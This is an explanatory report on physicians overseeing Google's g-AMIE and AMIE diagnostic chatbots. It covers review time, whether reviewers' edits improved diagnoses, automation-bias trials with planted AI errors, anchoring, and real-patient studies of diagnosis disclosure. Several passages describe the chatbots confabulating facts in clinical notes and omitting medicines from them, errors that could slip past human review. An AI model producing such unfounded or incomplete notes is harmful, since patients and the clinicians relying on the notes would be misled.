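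The overseeing physicians also spent effort cutting text from g-AMIE's long notes, and often removed the reasons given for the differential diagnosis. This makes a note quicker to read, but it can also hide errors. In the gallbladder case, the reasons contained the false premise that the patient had no pain in the upper right abdomen. A later doctor who saw only the ranked list of diagnoses could not have noticed this mistake.

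### Time and effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time a physician needed for a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the consultation time comes from the earlier AMIE study by Tu and colleagues, which used different physicians and scenarios. The saving might also be smaller compared with a spoken visit, because typing is slow.

Follow-ups would also reduce the time saved. Suppose a text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12 (invented numbers in the right proportion). If 4 patients in 60 need a full consultation after the review, the average rises to about 13 minutes. If 40% of patients need one, no time is saved. A physician who is actually responsible for the patient might request follow-ups more often than the study's reviewers did.

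g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Even so, the reviewers rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 75% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 65% for the early-career physicians.

The seven physicians found editing mentally demanding, often because one note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. Before their interviews, they rated the work on a modified NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Because they answered from memory and the study has no comparable figure for an ordinary clinic, it is unclear whether the review was more tiring than the work it would replace.

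Many US hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages, so clinics already have some experience of correcting AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Many felt less burdened, but measurements did not consistently show that they saved time.

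Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study with similar findings, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). g-AMIE may avoid some of this problem because it interviews the patient before drafting anything. But the pilots are still a reason to measure time in real clinics, because clinicians who felt less burdened did not reliably spend less time.

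### Did the edits improve the diagnoses?

g-AMIE's diagnoses were better than the clinicians'. An automated rater compared each list with the scenario's correct answer, and g-AMIE had the right condition at the top in 81.7% of cases. The right condition appeared somewhere on its list in 91.7%.

Independent physicians then judged whether the reviewers' edits had made the diagnoses more or less appropriate. They judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, worsened them in 13 (21.7%) and left them about the same in 43.

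| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Reviewers' edits to the plans tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was one of its strengths, but improve its recommendations for follow-up. Raters considered the final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% that there had not been enough information to decide.

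The review may still have been useful despite these poor results, because a diagnosis score doesn't measure most safety advice. Amy Zhang's reviewer told her to go to hospital if the vomiting came back before anyone had seen her. That advice could not have improved her diagnosis score, but one such warning might matter more than several small changes to the order of a list of possible diagnoses.

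Overall results also remained better for g-AMIE. Raters judged the interview, note, edits and decision, taken together, favourably in 68.3% of its cases, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the early-career physicians. Much of that lead probably came from the drafts.

### Why the review did not help more

Some of the apparent harm could be regression towards the mean, as Vedadi and colleagues suggest, because notes that scored high by luck would tend to score lower on a second rating. A note that already has top marks also cannot score higher.

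Few of g-AMIE's diagnoses improved, probably because there was little room for improvement. The correct condition was already first in 49 of its 60 cases, which left 11 to fix on that measure, compared with 28 for the early-career physicians.

It explains the 13 worsened cases less well. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of harm, especially since the study measured many outcomes. Rating the unedited notes twice would have shown how much scores fall without any edits, but Vedadi and colleagues don't report doing this.

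There is also a way for edits to lower g-AMIE's scores and raise the clinicians' without any statistical illusion. Let *a* be the share of drafts with the right diagnosis, *f* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *s* the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the share that is right becomes

*a* − *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer corrects 20% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 10% of right ones. If half the drafts are right, the review raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. If 80% are right, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 76%. At these rates, review improves accuracy only when fewer than two-thirds of the drafts are right.

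The more accurate the model's drafts are, the harder it is for the physician to improve on them. If 95% of drafts were right, a reviewer who corrected 20% of the wrong ones would still lower overall accuracy by introducing errors into more than about 1% of the right ones.

Another suggested explanation is that the reviewers had no training in the task. They had supervised clinicians before but had never used the cockpit. Practice would probably help them edit and know what to leave alone, but it may do less to help them resist plausible mistakes. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues described below, physicians made many such mistakes after 20 hours of training in using AI.

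Vedadi and colleagues also point to the reviewers' limited options. The reviewers could not phone the patient and had not been told which tests their imaginary clinic could offer. A reviewer might have deleted a scan because it was hard to get locally, and a rater with a different clinic in mind might have marked the deletion as a mistake. That could explain some of the worse plans, but it is harder to see why it would make a list of possible diagnoses worse.

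Finally, the ratings themselves may be unreliable. Vedadi and colleagues cite a study in which agreement between raters of emergency department notes collapsed once scribes began to write them. Evidence on AI-drafted messages also supports this explanation. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies written by a model or by health professionals. For replies with several raters, agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when ratings of the same reply are barely more alike than ratings of different replies. The correlation was 0.11 for information quality, 0.094 for style and 0.012 for whether the draft was usable.

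If the g-AMIE ratings were roughly as noisy, the noise could have hidden a real benefit or harm from the edits. The diagnosis ratings were probably more reliable, because the raters could see the correct answer.

These explanations are compatible. The data are consistent with a review that added some useful safety advice, made little difference to most diagnoses and occasionally replaced a good diagnosis with a worse one.

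### Experiments with deliberate errors

The g-AMIE study cannot show what share of errors the reviewers caught, because nobody put known errors into the notes. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers were consistently able to correct confabulations, but this finding comes from reading examples, not from counting the errors the reviewers missed. A more direct test is to plant errors and see who finds them, which measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

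Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources or recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

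Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Participating physicians given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

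The loss on the three flawed cases was probably greater than these averages suggest. It would be about 28 points if the errors affected only those cases. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, whereas an overseeing physician has to read the draft.

However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap reflects the help that the group given bad advice did not get. A study also needs people working without advice to show that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes one such study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to be right, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without advice.

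Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. Each image came with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right score 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

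The reviewers in the g-AMIE study were also experienced, so they may have been less easily misled by errors than junior doctors would be, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions also matters, because a physician who has approved many good g-AMIE notes in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be good.

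Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a useful clinical system, which might have put participants on their guard. If so, physicians would catch a smaller share of errors in practice. The experiments also gave participants the facts of the case separately from the machine's opinion, so a doctor could notice when the recommended diagnosis didn't fit the symptoms. In the cockpit, the software also conducts the interview that supplies the symptoms, and an error in that interview can make a wrong diagnosis appear to fit.

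The g-AMIE study's results are harder to apply to a real clinic because its reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had written the note. It therefore measured how they treat a colleague's draft in general. In a clinic they would know, and some would probably trust the software more than a junior colleague, while others would trust it less.

Physicians can also err in the opposite direction and ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to use conventional resources alone or with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional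 resources, so the physicians who used it missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

That result resembles the 13 g-AMIE cases in which edits made a diagnosis worse. Physicians may leave errors in place if they trust the software too much, or remove correct conclusions if they trust it too little. Simply asking reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore reduce missed errors but increase edits that make a diagnosis worse.

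### Does seeing the diagnosis first bias the physician?

Anchoring is the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. The cockpit shows g-AMIE's ranked diagnoses as soon as a case opens. A physician who reads "peptic ulcer disease, most likely" before Amy's answers will tend to interpret them with an ulcer in mind, and may pay less attention to details that suggest something else. The study had no reviewers who saw only the transcript, so it cannot show how strong this effect was.

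One possible remedy is to hide the Assessment and Plan until the physician has written down a diagnosis. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw the response of a system called CORA and passages it had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's response and could then change their own answer.

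The physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when only CORA was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right.

The physicians wrote their own answers first but still gave up about a third of their correct ones when CORA wrongly contradicted them. Answering first may have made them more resistant to wrong advice, but the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first. The physicians also gained less from CORA than they could have. On the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues report a majority judgement of the sources, CORA's accuracy works out at 87.5%, higher than the physicians' final score across the whole study.

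A trial by Everett and colleagues used both orders. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, reports that physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. But these results are averages, and the order could matter most in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

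Hiding g-AMIE's diagnosis from the physician would only partly solve the problem. g-AMIE's questions depend on its working diagnoses, so the transcript already reflects them. If an ulcer had been g-AMIE's leading diagnosis for Amy from early on, the transcript would contain many answers about meals and antacids and few about anything else, and the physician would be forming an independent view from evidence the software had selected. Asking the physician for a diagnosis first also takes time, so a service might do it only for cases with a danger sign or several similarly likely diagnoses.

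### Links, warnings and contact with the patient

The physicians in the design study wanted the transcript to verify the note, but finding one symptom in a long chat is tedious. Vedadi and colleagues do not describe any links between statements in the note and the messages they came from. Such links should make checking quicker, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

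The dermatology study suggests that citations can make wrong answers more convincing, as well as right ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited passages kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer kept their own in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting passages at random, so errors that seem well supported may simply be harder to recognise.

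Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for each recommendation did not remove the effect. g-AMIE's long justification of its diagnoses might likewise do more to persuade a reviewer than to help them check those diagnoses.

A link from a note to a transcript should be easier to judge than a link to a textbook, because the reader only has to check whether the patient said what is in the note. Such links would probably expose many confabulations. If the note in the gallbladder case had stated that the patient had no pain in the upper right abdomen, no message in the transcript would have supported it. But links cannot reveal what the note leaves out. Amy's ibuprofen was in the transcript but not in the note, so no link would have led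 the physician to it.

Research on software that drafts notes from recorded consultations shows the same difference. *For the record*, a review of these tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Clinicians who use such tools were present at the consultation and may remember what the note omits, but an overseeing physician has only the transcript.

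Software could also warn the reviewer about doubtful conclusions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Both the rating and the light were based on the average verdict of three language models from different families.

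The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it does not show how much of the automation bias the warnings removed. It also combined two kinds of warning, and either could account for most of the difference.

This approach would fit into the cockpit fairly easily. It would be best at catching errors of reasoning, such as a diagnosis that doesn't follow from the note. If g-AMIE never asked about black stools, three more models reading the same transcript could at most point out the missing question. They could not supply the patient's answer, and a green light might make the physician less likely to look for it.

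Only the patient can supply it. A physician who phoned Amy could have asked about her stools, her pulse and how often she takes ibuprofen, and could have told her when to go to hospital. The overseeing physicians themselves asked for this kind of contact. Calls could be short and made only when needed. If one patient in five needed a five-minute call (invented numbers), calls would add an average of one minute to each review. A box for sending the patient one question would take even less of the physician's time, though the answer might come too late in an urgent case.

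All of these checks depend on the physician having time for them. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a drafted note. A g-AMIE reviewer also has to learn the case, read the chat and approve a diagnosis. If a clinic allowed five minutes for all of this, most physicians would probably read the note, glance at the message and open the transcript only when something looked odd. They would then miss errors that leave the note looking sensible.

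Setting aside time for reviews, free from other patients, would let physicians check the notes properly, but it would use up some of the time the system is meant to save. A clinic could try to recover that time by having the software write shorter notes. g-AMIE's reviewers spent part of their effort cutting text that the software could have left out.

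## What has happened with real patients?

Google's published tests of g-AMIE used patient actors, so the evidence from real patients comes from other systems. These systems differ from g-AMIE and from each other in whether the software could give the patient a possible diagnosis and in when a clinician looked at its work. The table compares AMIE's clinic study in Boston, a Google agent that helps people prepare for appointments, the patient intake system of the US telehealth company K Health, and Mo, the French chat service.

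| System | Could patients hear possible diagnoses from it? | When did a clinician look? |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Yes, as topics to discuss at their appointment | Throughout the chat, and often again before the appointment |
| Google's visit-preparation agent | Its prompt forbade diagnoses | Only afterwards, for research |
| K Health's intake | Apparently not | After the interview, and before any prescription |
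| Mo | Possibly, since it gave health advice | Within 15 minutes of each reply |

The visit-preparation agent had a rule somewhat like g-AMIE's but no physician's review. AMIE in Boston had physicians watching but no such rule.

### The Boston clinic study

From April to November 2025, patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, meaning one for a new problem that needed attention soon but was not an emergency. Alphabet funded the study. Brodeur and colleagues released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October, as Google's Mike Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

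The interview was much like g-AMIE's, up to the summary that the patient could correct. AMIE then presented possible diagnoses in tentative terms, with disclaimers, and answered questions until the patient ended the chat. Some patients also received next steps to discuss at the appointment, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

The researchers chose patients for whom AI history-taking was relatively safe. Participants had to be adults already registered at the practice, with English as their main language and a single main complaint. Clinic staff also had to judge that they did not need emergency care. The study excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because a physician followed each chat through a shared screen. They were younger than the practice's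 usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

Of 140 people who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Of the 14 who started but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for five more. The other two raised a concern during the chat that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. A service that screens out risky cases by asking people why they are coming will probably miss some in the same way.

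Seven internal medicine physicians took turns as supervisors. They had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that someone might come to harm, whether the patient or another person
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same video call, addressed any concerns and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician then saw the patient at the appointment.

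### What the supervisors caught

No supervisor had to stop a chat. The journal version covers the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. TechTarget reports that in these conversations supervisors flagged one confabulation (the study calls it a hallucination) and clarified clinical points in five cases.

The preprint reports only three remarks by supervisors and describes each one. AMIE had told one patient that a past operation was still to come, and the supervisor corrected the date. Another supervisor asked extra questions to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. A third explained to a patient when to seek emergency care.

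The last two remarks are the kind of help Amy Zhang needed when she mentioned the coffee grounds. A physician overseeing asynchronously cannot give it during the chat.

It is reassuring that none of these conversations was stopped, but the patients had been screened and knew a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this probably made patients less likely to challenge AMIE, for example with evidence they had found online. Nobody in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show how AMIE would deal with someone who did.

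Physicians who later read the transcripts rated few of the histories poorly. They found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the medicines in one and the family history in four, though in 43 cases they considered it acceptable that AMIE had left out the family history. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took much longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and illnesses. The g-AMIE study could not have revealed this because its patient actors had their facts on the screen beside them.

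### How accurate were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first seven suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and at the top for 55 (56%).

These are good results for a text chat with no examination and no access to medical records. However, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so AMIE's suggestions were usually compared with the clinician's own judgement in those cases. Many of the clinicians had read the suggestions before the appointment, and if this influenced them, it would have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE did match the final diagnosis somewhat more often for these 52 patients, although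 they may have had more ordinary illnesses. Its accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing which was which. AMIE produced its full plans only for this comparison, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them. The physicians' ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

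AMIE had less information than the clinicians, who knew the patient's record, could examine the patient and could also read AMIE's interview. This gave AMIE reason to consider more conditions and suggest more tests, and it means the study was not a clean comparison between clinicians and an AI. The finding on practicality fits the g-AMIE study, where reviewers needed to edit the plan more often than any other part of the note. A physician overseeing such a system would probably spend a good deal of time removing tests that are reasonable in theory but not worth doing.

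### Did the clinicians read the transcript?

Clinicians returned a survey after 60 of the 98 appointments, and had read the transcript or summary beforehand in 44 of those 60. They said reading it helped them prepare in 33 of the 44 and could have changed their approach in 25, according to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*.

The 25 cases are 57% of the appointments for which a clinician reported reading the material, but only about a quarter of all 98. The real share might be higher, because clinicians returned no survey for 38 appointments and may have read the transcript before some of them. The answers are also opinions about usefulness, so they don't show that patients got better care.

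In 16 cases, the clinician had no chance to read the material. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice.

An unread transcript did limited harm in Boston because the patient had an appointment anyway and had already heard what AMIE suspected. Because g-AMIE can't give individualised diagnostic advice, its patients would have no answer until a physician read the transcript. A clinic that adopted this restriction would therefore need a much more reliable way to get cases to a physician.

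In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend less of the appointment gathering facts and more checking them and discussing what to do. The comments are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it cannot support numerical claims about benefits over ordinary care.

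### What did the patients think?

Patients became more positive about AI after the chat and remained so after the appointment. They rated AMIE highly for politeness, listening and putting them at ease. But fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

Patients rated AMIE lower than physicians did on the criteria that both groups used. The patients also tended to give lower ratings than the patient actors in earlier AMIE studies, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors. If so, the actors' high ratings of g-AMIE are probably inflated too.

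### Why the Boston study does not test the guardrail

AMIE was designed to tell patients which diagnoses it suspected, so a successful conversation in Boston could have repeatedly broken g-AMIE's rule against naming a diagnosis. The results therefore don't show whether a model can withhold a diagnosis that a worried patient keeps asking for.

AMIE had instructions to leave treatment plans and decisions to the clinician. Patients gave it lower ratings for involving them in treatment decisions and for providing a suitable plan, and over 20% said these criteria did not apply. This is what one would expect if AMIE mostly followed its instructions, but a satisfaction survey cannot show how often it did.

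The physician's review also came later than in g-AMIE's design, where the physician sees the software's conclusion first and decides whether the patient should see it. In Boston, the supervisor and the patient read it at the same time, and the supervisor could only interrupt or correct it afterwards. The study therefore tested whether a physician could limit the harm from the software's advice, not whether withholding that advice would have prevented the harm.

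The evidence on interviewing applies more readily because both systems took histories in much the same way. Real patients, with imperfect memories, mostly completed a long written interview, and most of the clinicians who read the result found it helpful.

### A randomised trial of visit preparation

Google has also tested an agent with a rule closer to g-AMIE's. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied US adults who used the Google Health app and wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. The trial ran from November 2025 to May 2026 and randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots.

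All three chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash and were instructed that they could not offer medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The control chatbot had little other guidance. The other two followed a fixed sequence in which they asked about the patient's concerns, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, answered general health questions, suggested questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. One gave shorter replies, but their results were similar and the researchers combined them.

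No clinician checked the replies before participants read them. The app displayed a notice that no professional had reviewed its output and that users should call emergency services in a medical emergency.

The analysis covers 802 people and 866 conversations. In the survey that followed, 73.8% of those who had used a structured agent felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57.0% of the control group. They were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%).

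Three primary care physicians rated 272 of the completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive in every part, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations. On safety, 93.7% of the structured conversations and 96.4% of the control conversations received good ratings in every part, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 12 of the 189 structured conversations therefore had at least one part that a physician did not rate as clearly safe. This count includes middling ratings, so not all 12 were necessarily dangerous.

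The trial measured how prepared people felt much better than it measured what happened at their appointments. In a later survey, only 59 people said they had seen a clinician, and about seven in ten in each group said they had brought up the topics they had prepared. More than 40% of the conversations ended before the agent had finished. Physicians rated only the finished conversations, so their ratings would miss anyone who gave up because the agent was unhelpful.

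Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and physicians' ratings of the same conversation. A chat that pleased the patient was not necessarily good by clinical standards, which is another reason not to judge such systems by satisfaction alone.

The trial provides little evidence about the guardrail, even though the prompts forbade diagnoses. The physicians rated whether the conversations were safe, appropriate, comprehensive and suited to the patient. An agent could do well on all of these and still tell a patient their probable diagnosis, especially if the diagnosis was correct.

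Some of the agent's intended work would also count as individualised advice under g-AMIE's definition. Its prompt included an instruction to encourage patients to ask their doctor about alternatives, such as trying a lifestyle change before a medicine or starting with a less invasive test. If the agent had suggested that Amy ask her doctor about changing her diet before taking an acid-suppressing drug, this would have been a recommendation about her treatment, even though it was phrased as a question for her doctor. Under the prompt's own limit, the agent could answer questions that needed only general medical knowledge, but not those that required clinical judgement.

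The agent was also designed to ask only enough to tailor its suggestions, not to take a full history. Tan and colleagues say a system meant to give clinicians detailed information might need longer interviews.

### Services in which clinicians check the work

K Health's system interviews patients before an online urgent care visit. It combines machine-learning models with fixed rules to propose diagnoses and plans. Brodeur and colleagues say that licensed clinicians review the transcript, and that patients receive a prescription only after a physician's review. They group it with earlier systems that collected information from patients without ending the conversation with a list of possible diagnoses. If they are right, the system divides the work between software and physician much as g-AMIE does, and it does so in an ordinary medical service.

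Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones for visits that had already taken place. Brodeur and colleagues cite this evaluation and infer that the AI could be a useful intake tool. The comparison is some evidence for the quality of what the software gives the physician, but it can't show whether the AI ever hinted at a diagnosis during the chat. It is also a poor test of oversight if the physicians saw the AI's recommendations before making their own, because they might then have agreed with the AI's mistakes.

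Mo gives patients health advice without a restriction like g-AMIE's and relies instead on its 15-minute review of each reply. Brodeur and colleagues cite the study of Mo as evidence that such a service is feasible and generally safe. They add that physicians thought highly of Mo's conversations and rarely had to intervene.

A patient who receives a wrong reply from Mo could act on it before the physician's rating arrives, though 15 minutes is short compared with the days that some patients in Boston waited for their appointment. Rating the replies takes a lot of the physician's attention. A physician who spent 30 seconds on each of 20 replies to one patient (invented figures) would spend ten minutes in total, spread over 20 interruptions. That is close to the 12 minutes for a full g-AMIE review in the earlier invented example, which the physician could do in one sitting.

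In China, a randomised trial with about 2,000 patients tested PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. This is better evidence on efficiency than the Boston study, because random assignment makes the comparison fair.

Shorter consultations do not always save the doctor time. If a consultation normally took ten minutes, PreA would cut it to about seven, but a doctor who spent two minutes reading the chatbot's report would save less than one minute overall. Consultation length also does not measure the quality of care. The specialist may have skipped questions because the report answered them well, or because it made the case look more settled than it was.

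The meaning of this result depends on what patients heard beforehand. A consultation can be short because the doctor starts with a good history, or because the patient already knows the likely diagnosis and needs less explanation. Only the first would support a system that withholds its conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues describe earlier chatbots for specialist consultations as collecting information without naming possible diagnoses at the end, which makes the first explanation more plausible. But not naming diagnoses is different from having a rule against individualised advice and checking whether the chatbot followed it.

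Google also has a randomised study with Included Health, a US company that provides medical care online. It should allow a fairer comparison with ordinary care than the Boston study did. In March 2026, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam still described controlled comparisons as future work.

### Should the software tell patients what it suspects?

AMIE and g-AMIE both form a differential diagnosis during the interview. The disagreement is over whether the patient should hear it before a physician has checked it. Neither of Google's studies with real patients compared the two policies. The Boston study allowed the AI to share possible diagnoses with all patients, but all three prompts in the visit-preparation trial prohibited this.

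Brodeur and colleagues see disclosure as an advantage because it lets the conversation go beyond collecting information and become more like counselling. The clinicians they interviewed said that patients came to the appointment with a coherent story and well-formed questions, unlike people who had searched their symptoms online and brought scattered information that did not apply to them. The clinicians also thought the patients were less anxious because they understood the problem better.

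These benefits may not have come from the diagnoses. Answering many careful questions about a pain probably helps people describe it, even without an explanation at the end. In the visit-preparation trial, structured conversations increased the share of people who felt prepared by 16.8 percentage points, even though the agent had instructions not to make a diagnosis.

Giving patients a possible diagnosis might still help. In an exploratory analysis, Tan and colleagues found that people whose list of topics included the causes of a disease were more confident of making the most of their appointment. But this was a correlation, and more confident people may have been more willing to ask about causes.

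Disclosure can also be argued for out of respect for the patient, whether or not it improves care. The facts in the interview came from her and concern her own body. Most adults can cope with hearing that cancer is unlikely but worth checking for. Withholding this from someone who has asked directly can seem condescending.

The strength of this argument depends largely on the delay. If a physician contacts Amy within an hour, g-AMIE has only postponed her answer until someone could check it. A five-day wait, the longest gap in the Boston study, is harder to justify. She might also turn to a consumer chatbot instead of waiting. Tan and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which a quarter of US adults said they used AI for health advice, and about six in ten of those used it for research before seeing a doctor.

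The main argument against disclosure is that it can cause false alarm. One patient in Boston read that lymphoma, a type of blood cancer, was among the possibilities, and a clinician reported that the patient seemed more anxious as a result. Libnanews, in *AMIE: Medical AI tested prior to consultation*, identifies this as the only case that a clinician rated somewhat harmful. Clinicians had read the transcript in 44 cases. However, they may not have noticed every worried patient, and the patient surveys were not designed to count them.

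Some false alarms are unavoidable if patients read a list written for doctors. If a patient has one illness and the list has seven entries, at least six of them are wrong. A physician wants to see lymphoma on the list even when it is improbable, as a reminder to check for swollen glands or order a blood test. Suppose that 2% of the patients for whom the software lists lymphoma have it (an invented figure). Even if lymphoma belongs on the list each time, 49 of every 50 patients who read the word will be frightened by a disease they don't have.

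Disclosure can also falsely reassure patients. AMIE's top suggestion differed from the final diagnosis for 43 of the 98 patients, and for ten of them the right condition was not among its first seven suggestions. A patient who reads that the most likely cause is harmless may decide that the appointment is unnecessary. There was little sign of this in the Boston study, where only two of the 100 patients missed their appointment, one because she was outside Massachusetts when her online visit was due and the other because the symptoms had gone. But these patients had volunteered for a study built around the appointment, so they may have been more likely than most to attend.

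The patients had also spoken to a physician right after the chat. The supervisor could correct a mistake, or explain that an alarming possibility was remote, before the patient had much time to dwell on it. The Boston results therefore apply to disclosure with a doctor on the call, and the doctor is probably the first thing a service would drop to save money. Without the supervisor, errors and gaps would have gone unaddressed until the appointment. The study probably understates the anxiety and false comfort that the same chat would cause if patients used it alone.

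Patients may not take in a list of conditions they are shown. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, participants sometimes failed to notice or remember the right condition, as one of the researchers explains in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard). A doctor who discloses a diagnosis can ask the patient to repeat it back and can correct any misunderstanding.

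Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation but was not associated with whether its diagnosis was right. A confidence threshold for disclosing diagnoses, intended to avoid the worst errors, would therefore have withheld some diagnoses without making the rest noticeably more reliable.

A service could ask patients at the start of the interview whether they want to read the possible diagnoses before a doctor has seen them, and explain that most of the conditions on the list will turn out not to apply. This would answer much of the argument from respect. It would not prevent every false alarm, because some people would agree without thinking, and others may regret agreeing when they read the word "lymphoma".

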